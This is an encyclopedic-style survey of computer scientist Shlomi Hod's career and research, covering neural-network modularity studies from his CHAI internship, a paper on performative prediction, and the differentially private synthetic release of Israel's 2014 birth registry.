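# Shlomi Hod: Career and Research in Interpretability, Privacy and Responsible AI

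## Career from cybersecurity to responsible AI

Shlomi Hod is a computer scientist who works on differential privacy and responsible AI. He is known mainly for a privacy-protected version of Israel's registry of live births, which he and the Israeli Ministry of Health released in February 2024, and for a course on AI, law and ethics. He has taught the course at universities in several countries and, in shortened form, to US Congress staff. Before that, he studied the internal structure of neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many small connections.

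Interpretability, the subject of his earliest papers, is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Responsible AI is work on designing, deploying and regulating AI with regard to fairness, privacy, transparency and liability. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's record can change the probability of any published result only by a bounded factor.

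Most public information about Hod's career comes from short biographies that he or his hosts published between 2020 and 2026. They agree on the outline, but some are outdated and few give exact dates. The fullest, the Foresight Institute's *Shlomi Hod*, is written in the first person and undated. Hod describes a 2025 job in the past tense, so he probably wrote it in late 2025 or in 2026.

### Before the doctorate

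Hod's earliest listed job was leading an algorithmic research team in cybersecurity. His 2023 USENIX conference biography, *Shlomi Hod*, describes the same job as leading "a data science and cybersecurity research team". Stanton's 2023 Boston University article, *Demystifying AI to Mitigate its Negative Consequences*, adds that he worked for the Israeli government in a role combining cybersecurity and data science, which may or may not be the same job. None of the biographies names the team's employer or gives the years.

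He then co-founded the Israeli Cyber Education Center and led the development of its nationwide computing programs for children and teenagers. In Hod's description for Foresight, the center aims to promote social mobility for groups underrepresented in the technology industry, including women, minorities and people from Israel's suburbs. He also co-wrote a tutorial-style Hebrew textbook on computer networks. Dates are missing here too, but the cybersecurity team came before the education center.

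Hod's first firmly dated role is a research internship in the summer of 2019 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety research center at the University of California, Berkeley. He worked on interpretability there, and papers on whether neural networks divide into modules followed in 2020 and 2021.

Hod's biographies from Boston University, USENIX, Foresight and his other hosts list no degree, subject or university from before his doctorate.

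### Doctorate and research posts

Hod took his doctorate in computer science at Boston University under Ran Canetti, who heads the university's center for reliable information systems and cybersecurity. He probably started in the autumn of 2020. HIIG's *Shlomi Hod*, a biography from his time at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, describes him as a first-year student, and Stanton describes him as a fourth-year candidate in 2023. By March 2021 he was describing himself, in Mozilla Festival's *Shlomi Hod*, as a doctoral student working on responsible AI.

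He was an associated researcher at HIIG in 2020 and 2021, as he began his doctorate. His work there was closer to policy than to computer science. In August 2020 he helped organize a three-day online workshop on automated tools in human resources. The following February he helped organize a two-week research clinic on targeted advertising, which addressed the risk that job-ad algorithms reinforce gender stereotypes. He and four colleagues edited the resulting publication, *Increasing Fairness in Targeted Advertising* (2021). HIIG also mentions occasional data science consulting for startups and companies, and now lists him as a former member.

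In the summer of 2022, Hod interned at Cortex, Twitter's machine learning group. He worked on improving toxicity models, which are designed to detect abusive posts, using "human-in-the-loop" methods that build human judgment into the process.

His next two posts both involved differential privacy. From September 2023 to August 2024 he visited Columbia University to collaborate with Rachel Cummings, a specialist in the subject. In the summer of 2024 he was a fellow at Harvard with OpenDP, which develops open-source software for differential privacy. OpenDP's *Recap* (2024) lists him as one of three visiting fellows that year, along with a data engineer from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office and a researcher from MIT, but does not describe his project.

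Hod probably finished his doctorate in the year or so before October 2025, though the exact date is unclear. Weizenbaum Institute's *Shlomi Hod, PhD* gives him the title in its heading, but the text below still describes him as a final-year candidate. That text places the Columbia visit and the OpenDP fellowship in "the past year", so it was probably current in late 2024 or the first half of 2025. Federation of American Scientists' *Shlomi Hod* has the same outdated wording. He had the degree by October 2025, according to GovWare's *Shlomi Hod*, a speaker biography for a cybersecurity event in Singapore.

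No biography gives the title of his dissertation. The bibliography site CSAuthors has a category for doctoral theses, but its page *Shlomi Hod* lists only eight papers from 2020 to 2025 and no thesis. Such databases often miss theses, so the omission does not suggest that anything is wrong.

In 2025 Hod was a senior researcher at Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), where he worked on data privacy. He is also an associate researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which studies digital society, in its research group on the security and transparency of digital processes. His start date there is not public, but he seems to have joined before he graduated, since the institute still describes him as a doctoral candidate. If so, the two posts may have overlapped.

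He has also worked outside universities. In October 2025, GovWare introduced him as senior advisor at Red Alpha Cybersecurity, in charge of its AI and data courses, and as co-founder of Praixf.ai, a responsible AI lab and consultancy. Neither role appears in the Foresight biography or in PyCon DE & PyData's *Shlomi Hod* (April 2026), so it is unclear whether he still holds them.

Hod's most recent dated biography, from April 2026, accompanied a 90-minute tutorial on using OpenDP's software to analyze sensitive data. He gave the tutorial with Marcel Neunhoeffer at a German conference for Python programmers. In their announcement, they justified this approach by pointing out that removing names, or publishing only totals and averages, has repeatedly failed to protect the people in a dataset.

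The Foresight Institute includes Hod's biography under "People" on its website, with no mention of a grant, fellowship or talk, so it is not clear why he is listed. Foresight is an American nonprofit that funds AI projects in science and safety and runs shared workspaces in San Francisco and Berlin, as it explains in *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*.

### Theoretical work on predictions that change their subjects

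During his doctorate, Hod also co-wrote a paper outside interpretability and privacy. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) studied predictions that change the behavior of the people they are about, with effects that build up over time. They proved that, under certain conditions, an institution that keeps retraining its model on the latest data will settle on a model close to the best one available. The three, all at Boston University and credited equally, presented the paper in 2022 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics.

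Their running example is a bank. It publishes a model for deciding who is creditworthy, applicants change how they use their credit cards in order to look better to it, and the bank's data shift as a result. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt had given this effect the name performative prediction in 2020, on the assumption that the population responds only to the model now in use. Brown and colleagues let the past matter too. If d is the current state of the population and θ is the model that the bank publishes, the next state is

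d′ = Tr(d; θ),

where Tr is a fixed rule that the bank does not know in advance. This makes room for applicants who hear about a new model late and are still adapting to an old one. The goal is a "stable pair": a model and a population such that the population stays put under the model, and no other model predicts that population better.

Retraining does not always converge. In one of the paper's examples, the population is a single number d, and the best model predicts exactly that number. Each round the population moves to 1 + s·d + s·θ, where θ is the model's prediction and s measures how strongly the population reacts. Because retraining sets θ equal to d, the next value is 1 + 2s·d, and the gap between successive models is multiplied by 2s each round. The models converge to 5 when s = 0.4 but grow without limit when s = 0.6. A population with no memory would move to 1 + s·θ and converge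 for any s below 1, so memory alone can make retraining unstable.

The general theorem likewise requires that the population react weakly enough. It also requires the measure of prediction error to be smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The number of rounds needed to get within δ of a stable pair then grows only in proportion to log(1/δ). Brown and colleagues compared this with a policy in which the bank waits for the population to settle before it retrains. Their guarantee for that policy is weaker, at log²(1/δ) rounds, but the policy can reach the same point with less retraining when some groups learn of a new model later than others.

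The assumption of a bowl-shaped error excludes the training of modern neural networks. The theorem's optimum is also limited. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that it is the best single model to deploy over the long term, which leaves out strategies that steer a population through a planned series of models. Even so, other researchers have taken up the setting. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends it to populations that may respond in any way to the full history of models, and credits Brown, Hod and Kalemaj with introducing it. The three, however, cite Li and Wai (2021) for an earlier version with memory, in which the next data point depends on the last one sampled and not on the population as a whole.

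### Changes in his stated interests

The biographies also show what Hod considered his field at different times. The HIIG text, from his first doctoral year, lists an interest in responsible AI, particularly interpretable machine learning and the effects of algorithms on society, but does not mention differential privacy.

By 2023 Hod was working on both privacy and interpretability. The USENIX biography lists data releases protected by differential privacy, methods for interpreting neural networks, and work to bring computer science and law closer together. Stanton gives nearly the same list for that year, but narrows the data releases to synthetic versions of government data, meaning artificial records that imitate the real ones.

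Later descriptions of Hod's work no longer mention interpretability. The Weizenbaum Institute and the Federation of American Scientists use the same text, from late 2024 or early 2025, which describes research on tools for deploying responsible computing systems in the real world, "with an emphasis on differential privacy". The Weizenbaum Institute lists his fields as responsible AI, differential privacy and technology policy. For Foresight, Hod lists technical AI governance, deployable differential privacy, and support for evidence-based policymaking on AI and privacy. Technical AI governance is the engineering side of overseeing AI, for example working out how a regulator could test a system or check a developer's claims about it.

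His publications moved away from interpretability before his biographies did. In the CSAuthors list, the three papers on modules in neural networks date from 2020 and 2021, and no later paper is about interpretability. The two publications from 2022 are the AISTATS paper and "Data science meets law", an article in *Communications of the ACM*. All three from 2024 and 2025 are about differential privacy. He still named interpretability as an interest in 2023, about two years after his last listed paper on it. The list dates the change only roughly, because it may be incomplete and he may have worked on interpretability without publishing.

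Responsible AI appears in some form in all of Hod's biographies, from the HIIG one to the most recent. Hod gives no reason in any of them for leaving out interpretability.

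## Internship at CHAI and the search for modules in neural networks

Hod's 2019 internship at CHAI led to three papers on whether trained neural networks contain modules, which are groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak connections to the rest. He wrote them with Daniel Filan (then a doctoral student at Berkeley), Filan's advisor Stuart Russell, and others. They found that many image-recognition networks divide into such groups more cleanly than expected by chance, though not very cleanly. The evidence that the groups have different functions is weaker.

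In his dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) explained why modules would be useful. Modern networks can have trillions of weights, too many to inspect one by one. If a network consisted of modules, researchers could study each one separately, as programmers do with the parts of a program. Filan hoped this would help them predict how an AI system would behave in new situations and whether it might pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

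### The three papers and their authors

The first paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, came out in March 2020. It credits Hod as an equal contributor, with the names listed in random order. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) cites it under its original title, "Neural networks are surprisingly modular", and lists its authors as Filan, Hod, Cody Wild, Andrew Critch and Russell. In the acknowledgments, Hod thanks Dmitrii Krasheninnikov for conversations "throughout the summer of 2019", when he was an intern.

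Two papers from 2021 replaced it. Hod is third of six authors on the March paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which lists him, Filan and Stephen Casper as its primary authors. He is the first-listed of three equal lead authors on the October paper, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, again with Filan and Casper. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) cites a paper by Hod and the same colleagues as "Detecting modularity in deep neural networks", probably an earlier version of the October paper.

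Russell co-wrote all three papers, but no public source names Hod's day-to-day supervisor. Filan thanks Russell as his advisor and Hod as a collaborator. When CHAI announced the March 2021 paper, it described the authors only as "CHAI researchers and former interns".

### How the method works

The method treats a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each connection between neurons in neighboring layers is an edge. An edge's strength is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a strongly negative weight counts as much as a strongly positive one.

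A score called the normalized cut, or n-cut, then measures how cleanly a given division separates the neurons:

n-cut = sum over all groups X of W(X, rest) / vol(X)

Here W(X, rest) is the total weight of the connections that leave group X. vol(X) is the sum of the total connection weights of the neurons in X, so connections inside the group count twice, once from each end. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division.

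For example, a network might have two inputs, a1 and a2, and two outputs, b1 and b2. The connections a1–b1 and a2–b2 have weight 0.9, and the crossed connections a1–b2 and a2–b1 have weight 0.1. If the groups are {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}, the connections between them have a total weight of 0.2. Each neuron has a total connection weight of 1, so each group has a volume of 2. The n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2.

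If a1 has both 0.9 weights instead, it connects strongly to both outputs, and a2 connects weakly to both. The network has the same four weights but no longer divides cleanly. The best split separates a2 from everything else, which gives 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/3.8, or about 1.05.

The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the average share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups. In the example, this share rises from 10% to about 53%.

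Real networks have too many possible divisions to check them all, so the team used an approximation called spectral clustering. To find k groups, the algorithm builds a matrix called the normalized Laplacian from the connection weights and computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron k coordinates, and strongly connected neurons tend to end up close together. The standard k-means algorithm then sorts nearby neurons into groups.

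Any unevenness in the weights makes a network easier to divide, so a low n-cut does not prove much by itself. The team shuffled the weights at random within each layer, divided the shuffled network in the same way, and repeated this many times. The shuffled copies have the same weights as the trained network, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut, the arrangement of its weights must be responsible.

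### Small networks and the role of pruning

For the 2020 paper, the team trained small networks on three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles, which the team shrank and converted to grayscale). Each network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After the initial training, the team pruned each network by removing small weights in stages until 90% of all its weights were gone. They chose pruning because pressure to use fewer connections is a plausible cause of modularity in living things.

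They trained ten networks for each condition, divided each network into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffled copies. They repeated the experiment with dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step.

| Images | Dropout | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffled copies | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
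| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

Surprisingly, dropout did not blur the groups of neurons, although it discourages a neuron from relying on just a few others and so might be expected to spread connections out. Among the networks trained without dropout, those trained on CIFAR-10 were the exception, with five of the ten less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies. Poor accuracy does not explain this, since the CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 42% of new images correctly with or without dropout.

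The differences are small in absolute terms. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* acknowledges that its networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In the MNIST networks trained without dropout, an average of about half of a group's connection weight led outside the group. The share was 43% in the most clusterable set and about 60% in untrained networks.

To find out whether training always has this effect, the team trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. The networks could not learn the labels of 60,000 images, and after pruning, none of the 20 was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorized every label, and each was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST. Networks therefore seem to become more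 clusterable when they learn, even if the labels are meaningless.

This result also bears on an objection to the emphasis on pruning. In the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, a reviewer, Zach, wrote that pruning could perhaps be defined in terms of clusterability, which would make the finding less interesting, and that pruning is not common practice. Filan replied that some very sparse graphs, called expander graphs, are minimally clusterable. He acknowledged that they could not serve as neural networks, but said they show that removing connections need not produce groups. He also noted that the pruned networks were more clusterable than randomly shuffled networks with equally few connections.

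The experiments are a better response to the objection than expander graphs are. Pruning did not make networks that had failed to learn more clusterable than their shuffled copies. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, March 2021) also reported the same kind of structure without pruning. Of 20 unpruned networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, half of them with dropout, each had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies. The margin was slim, however. For MNIST without dropout, using twelve groups instead of four, the average n-cut was 10.02, against 10.17 for the shuffled copies.

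The results were similar when the team divided networks into four, seven, ten or twelve groups, but when it divided pruned networks into only two, no network was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies.

### Larger networks and attempts to encourage modules

The March 2021 paper also covered convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters and were then the usual choice for image recognition. None of 40 small pruned networks was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, but nine of the ten larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 with both dropout and pruning were.

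The team then tested six well-known networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Five were more clusterable than all 100 of their shuffled copies, and the sixth, Inception-V3, was more clusterable than 99. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut, at 2.91, but its shuffled copies averaged 2.94, so nearly all of its clusterability must come from something that shuffling preserves, probably its design, which has separate branches. Rohin Shah, who runs the Alignment Newsletter, urged caution about these large networks because the clustering algorithm was less stable on them.

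Filan and colleagues suspected that modules form when a task has parts that a network can work on separately. To test this, they squeezed two MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images side by side into one. In one version, both halves belonged to the same class and the network had to name it. In the other, each half came from a random class, numbered 0 to 9, and the network had to give the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers. A network doing the second task benefits from processing the halves separately and combining the results at the end.

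As they had predicted, all 20 networks trained on the adding task were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, compared with 13 of the 20 trained on the naming task. The n-cut results were less clear, because on Fashion-MNIST the adding networks scored slightly worse than the naming networks. Contrary to another prediction, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines were no more clusterable than networks trained on the lines alone. Filan later wrote in his dissertation that no simple theory predicts which datasets produce clusterable networks.

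The team also tried two ways to encourage modules:

- **A penalty during training.** Some eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian are low when a network is easy to divide, so the team penalized high ones. In small pruned networks, this cut the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the n-cut also fell, but the shuffled copies scored lower still.
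- **A head start.** Before training, the team assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups at random, then strengthened the weights within groups and weakened those between them. For pruned MNIST networks, the average n-cut was 5.75, compared with 8.88 after an ordinary start, with no loss of accuracy. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

### Whether the groups do different jobs

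The n-cut describes how neurons connect but not what they do. The 2020 paper offered, in its own words, "almost no understanding of the specific function" of the modules. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* by measuring two properties of groups of neurons, importance and coherence. A group is important if the network becomes less accurate without it, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same features of an image.

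They split each group by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. To measure importance, they disabled the piece and recorded the drop in accuracy. To measure coherence, they generated an image designed to activate the whole piece as strongly as possible, since a strong joint response suggests that the neurons detect related features. They also checked whether pieces specialized in particular classes, such as trucks or cats. Disabling a specialized piece should hurt accuracy on its class more than on others, and the network should assign its generated image to one class with high confidence.

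Their main score, the Fisher statistic, is about 0.98 if the pieces are no different from random sets, and rises when unusually many pieces rank near the top. For importance, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.54 across the networks tested. For coherence, measured by the response to generated images, it was also above chance in nearly every case and reached 2.67. But the pieces showed almost no sign of specializing in classes. In VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks, disabling a piece usually affected the classes more evenly than disabling a random set did.

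A high Fisher statistic also does not mean that most pieces are important. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the typical piece was less important than a random set of neurons, even though more pieces than expected were highly important. Hod and colleagues therefore presented their method as a way to find groups worth studying further. It cannot identify what a group does, and they were not sure that importance and coherence reliably indicate a function people could understand.

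Grouping neurons by their weights worked about as well as grouping them by how their activity correlates, and it doesn't require running the network on any data.

### Later research

*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange et al., 2022) also found that dropout greatly increases modularity. But it found different groups of neurons depending on whether it compared how they relate to a network's inputs or to its outputs. A network may therefore have no single correct division into modules.

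Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, adapted the spectral clustering method and concluded that ordinary trained networks are "highly enmeshed". When they divided a CIFAR-10 network into two groups, about 60% of the squared weight in a layer stayed within groups, compared with 50% for a random division. This is close to the 2020 paper's concession that the structure is detectable but weak.

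They then trained networks to keep their weights within preset groups. Some groups in the CIFAR-10 network did specialize, including one that was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but groups in ordinary networks specialized as well. In a language model trained on chemistry problems, they found hardly any specialization with or without enforced groups. The separation did produce smaller circuits (the sets of connections that carry out a particular task) in the CIFAR-10 network, which should make them easier to study.

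In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) compared this approach with one that makes groups of neurons compete instead of constraining the weights. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stays active, and training encourages the network to use all groups about equally. They measured how much information the most active group gives about an image's class, on a scale from 0 to about 1.39 for four groups. Enforced weight clusters scored 0.049, barely above the 0.036 of an ordinary network, while competition scored 0.649. Accuracy was 58% to 59% in all three.

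Their removal test gave a less one-sided result. In the same layer, disabling a group from the clustered network reduced accuracy on the classes most associated with it by 21.9 percentage points more than on other classes. The gap was 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 in an ordinary network. However, the clustered network concentrated its classes in some groups, while competition spread them evenly. Enforced clusters can therefore matter more for some classes than for others, even if they do not divide the classes neatly.

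Neurons may also be the wrong unit to group. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argued that two functions can share neurons and still be separate if each depends on a different pattern of activity across them. They trained a network on 11 tasks, chose two unrelated ones, and looked for parts whose removal would disrupt one but not the other. When the parts had to be sets of neurons, the separation score was 0.00. It rose to 0.37 when they allowed rotated combinations of neurons, and to 0.47 with a wider range of combinations.

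Hod and Filan's method assigns every neuron to a single group, so it would miss modules of this kind. However, it needs only the weights, whereas Saha and colleagues had to know which two tasks they wanted to separate. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes another alternative, which also uses spectral clustering, but on components extracted from a network's weights, grouping those that are important for the same inputs. This method recovered the circuits in artificial models where they were already known.

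## Releasing Israel's birth registry with differential privacy

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published a table of 165,915 single births from 2014, which Hod and his doctoral advisor, Ran Canetti, had helped design. The rows are synthetic records generated by a statistical model fitted to the national birth registry. The table passed every accuracy test the designers had set. It also carries a guarantee of differential privacy, but the guarantee is weak in the worst case. Hod later co-wrote a paper questioning how he and Canetti had chosen its strength.

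Each row has six fields: the month of birth, the mother's age, her number of live births, the week of pregnancy (in six categories), and the baby's sex and birth weight.

*Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (Hod and Canetti, 2024) describes the design and the reasons for it. The paper appeared in May 2024, and Hod and Canetti (2025) published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy a year later. The abstract of an earlier talk, *Designing the Pilot Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (Hod and Canetti, 2023), dates the release to July 2023. That may be when the ministry produced the data, but neither text explains the difference in dates.

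### What the ministry wanted

Deleting names from the registry would not have been enough to protect privacy. Someone who knows a neighbor's age and her baby's sex and month of birth might find only one row that fits, and then learn the baby's weight and how many children the neighbor has had.

Ministry officials asked for microdata, with one row per birth, which researchers can filter and cross-tabulate as they like. They rejected summary tables with a little random noise in each count, a common way to apply differential privacy. Publishing the real rows would have violated differential privacy, so the alternative was synthetic data. But officials distrusted artificial records, which they saw as "fake". Hod and Canetti responded with two new requirements, faithfulness and face privacy.

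Faithfulness means that the released table resembles the real one row by row, not only in its totals. Suppose a registry lists two babies, one born at 28 weeks weighing 1,100 grams and one born at 40 weeks weighing 3,400 grams. A synthetic table that swapped the two weights would have the right average weight and number of premature births, but neither row would look like a real birth.

Realistic rows can be compatible with privacy. Many births are alike, so a model that has learned only general patterns can produce rows that resemble real ones without copying them.

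Face privacy means that no row in the released table is unique, even though the rows are artificial. A unique synthetic row need not correspond to anyone, so removing it does not strengthen the mathematical guarantee. But a mother who found a single row matching her details could easily think that the ministry had exposed her. The requirement protects against that impression, but it also removes some rare combinations that may interest medical researchers.

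### The formal guarantee

A procedure M is differentially private with privacy loss budget ε if

Pr[M(D) in Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in Y]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set Y of possible results. M has to involve chance, so that the same data can lead to different outputs. Pr is the probability over M's random choices, and e is the constant 2.718.

For the registry, D could be the real data and D′ the same data with one birth changed. Any table the ministry might publish must then be at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. If ε is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by at most about 11%, so the table reveals very little about any one birth. If ε is 1, one probability can be up to about 2.7 times the other.

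The inequality must hold for all possible datasets, so it protects against an attacker who already knows every record except one. This protection holds regardless of what other information the attacker has or later finds.

### How the procedure worked

The ministry ran all computations on the real records inside a secure environment that it controlled. The procedure had six steps:

1. Choose a configuration, meaning the settings for preparing the data and fitting the model.
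2. Fit a model to the real births with PrivBayes, an algorithm that works out which fields depend on which others and adds noise to what it learns.
3. Sample artificial births from the model.
4. Delete every unique row.
5. Test the result against a list of acceptance criteria, each an error measure with a threshold.
6. Publish the table if it passes every test. Otherwise, discard it and start again.

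Only steps 2 and 5 use the privacy budget, because only they access the real data. Fitting the model used 4 and the tests used 0.99. The tests compare the synthetic table with the real one, so their results could also reveal something about a real birth. The published error figures therefore contain a little noise.

One attempt therefore cost 4.99. In ordinary accounting, the costs of repeated attempts add up, so ten attempts would have cost 49.9, which is far too much to offer any meaningful guarantee. Hod and Canetti instead used private selection, a technique that Liu and Talwar had introduced in 2019. It charges for only two attempts, however many the procedure needs:

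(4 + 0.99) × 2 = 9.98

The reason is that nobody outside the secure environment sees the failed attempts. Let a be the probability that one attempt produces a particular acceptable table, and let p be the probability that it produces any acceptable table. If the procedure runs until it succeeds, it publishes that particular table with probability a/p. Changing one birth can raise a by a factor of at most e^4.99 and lower p by at most the same factor, so a/p can change by a factor of at most e^9.98.

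After the run, Hod and Canetti found an error in their calculation of a sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change a result. Sensitivity determines how much noise a measurement needs, so underestimating it means adding too little. They corrected the affected measurement's share of the privacy budget from 0.02 to 0.04. Private selection doubles this increase, so the total budget rises by 0.04 and the maximum probability ratio by about 4%. The paper that reports the error also gives the total of 9.98, which presumably includes the correction. The mistake slightly weakened the privacy guarantee but did not make the published birth data less accurate.

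### Accuracy of the published table

The released table met all the acceptance criteria. The error in table counts was 0.440%, against a limit of 1%, and the error for faithfulness was 3.876%, against a limit of 5%.

These criteria covered the analyses that the people consulted had asked for. The table may be less accurate for other analyses, such as a study of how four of the fields interact.

### How much protection the guarantee gives

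At ε = 9.98, the maximum probability ratio is about 21,600. Suppose an attacker knows every other record in the registry and thinks a certain baby is equally likely to have weighed 2,000 or 3,000 grams. The guarantee would allow the published table to make the attacker 99.995% sure of one of those weights. It would also allow a suspicion of one in a million to rise to about 2%.

Hod and Canetti concede that this is weak protection against a worst-case attacker, but argue that realistic attackers know much less, so the table should protect people better in practice than it formally guarantees. This is plausible, because a model of general patterns among 165,915 births is unlikely to depend heavily on any one of them. But the formal guarantee does not establish this extra protection, which depends on what attackers are likely to know.

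### *Attaxonomy* and realistic attackers

*Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024), from the same month, proposed a more precise way to describe attackers and used the birth registry as its case study. It divides an attack into three roles. The Crafter determines where the data and the target come from. The Attacker has certain knowledge and a goal, such as working out one missing detail or a whole record. The Evaluator decides what counts as success, usually by comparing the Attacker with someone who has the same knowledge but has not seen the release.

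That comparison matters because the ministry and the Central Bureau of Statistics already publish yearly birth totals for every field, and for some pairs of fields, without differential privacy. An attacker who guesses a detail correctly may have needed only those totals.

Cummings and colleagues described three attackers who might take an interest in the registry:

- **A health organization.** Israel has four state-mandated health organizations, each with complete medical records for part of the population. One of them might try to reconstruct the births that the others handled.
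- **A chain of baby stores.** Purchases may reveal a baby's sex and date of birth. The chain might use the release to infer how many children a customer has.
- **A curious individual.** A neighbor might look for one particular birth, while a journalist testing the ministry's promises might be satisfied with finding anyone's.

They also asked whom the privacy guarantee should cover. Each row describes one birth, but a few mothers may have had two single births in 2014, and a guarantee for individual rows protects them less than other mothers.

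According to the paper, the registry's designers, including Hod, set the budget by looking for the smallest amount that would allow sufficiently accurate tests and the smallest amount that would give each attempt at least a 10% chance of passing them. They also capped the total at 10, which is in the middle of the range for earlier releases by other organizations. Cummings and colleagues pointed out that those releases involved very different data and risks, so their budgets are a poor guide to what is safe for birth data. The designers could have tested specific attacks, by calculation or experiment, and told the ministry how likely each was to succeed.

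The case study does not carry out these attacks either. Instead, the paper proves general limits for the curious individual, who knows what the population looks like but has no records from the dataset. Let κ be the best chance of guessing a random person's record closely enough without seeing the release. With the release, the chance is at most

e^ε · κ

for a person picked at random from the dataset. An attacker who succeeds by matching anyone at all has an easier task, and the limit is n times higher, where n is the number of records:

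n · e^ε · κ

The extra factor arises because one guess has n chances to be right. If a particular record has a probability of 1/n, someone who always guesses it will match at least one person about 63% of the time without seeing any release. A match is therefore poor evidence of a leak unless researchers compare it with this baseline.

The limit for a random person is no lower than the one already known for an attacker who has all the other records. Cummings and colleagues showed that a procedure can nevertheless provide one kind of protection without the other. Their example normally publishes nothing, but publishes one person's record in full if all the other records consist of zeros. Such a dataset almost never occurs, so the procedure is nearly harmless on average. It is not differentially private, because differential privacy rules out such disclosures even when they are rare.

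The new limits are probably too loose to be useful for the birth registry. The limit for guessing a random birth exactly is below 100% only if the most common combination of the six fields accounts for less than one birth in 21,600, or fewer than eight in the whole table. There are 24 combinations of month and sex, with about 6,900 births in each on average. For every full combination to have fewer than eight births, those 6,900 would have to be spread evenly over about 900 combinations of the other four fields. Real births are much more concentrated, since most babies are born near term and at a normal weight. The theorem therefore neither confirms nor counts against Hod and Canetti's reply about realistic attackers. Testing the reply would require actual attacks on the release, or limits that take into account how PrivBayes works.

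### Substitutes for public data

The designers also had to choose the model's settings and divide up the privacy budget before using the real records, because every trial run on those records would have weakened the privacy protection. They practiced on public birth data from the United States, the only open dataset of the kind they could find. This helped them narrow down the configurations and estimate how accurate the release would be at different budgets.

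Other agencies may have no such dataset. In *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025) tested whether a language model could generate a substitute. The model is given only a short description of the data and a list of the fields with their permitted values, so creating the substitute uses none of the privacy budget. For births, they reasoned that a panel of epidemiologists could describe how premature birth relates to weight, and a computer could generate records from that description. They used language models in place of the panel.

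They tried two methods, each with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In one, the model writes out rows of data directly. In the other, it first lists constraints (for example, a ten-year-old cannot have more than ten years of schooling), then decides which fields influence which, and writes a formula for each field. A program then generates records from the formulas.

The test data came from the US census (23,006 records), a Spanish disability survey (1,469) and a workplace survey (1,400). For each, the team treated one part as private and a related part, such as an earlier year of the survey, as ordinary public data. They chose recent surveys to reduce the risk that the language models had already seen the answers.

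The substitutes worked best for pretraining, which trains a classifier on public data before private data. The team scored classifiers by how often they ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. At ε = 1, ordinary public data raised the score on the disability survey by 0.19, and rows written by Claude raised it by 0.17. On the workplace survey, Claude's step-by-step method did better than ordinary public data at most privacy budgets.

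Neither kind of pretraining helped on the census data, probably because the dataset is large. A larger dataset needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee, so it gains less from pretraining. When Hod and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5% of the census records, pretraining helped again, and Claude's data worked better than the ordinary public data.

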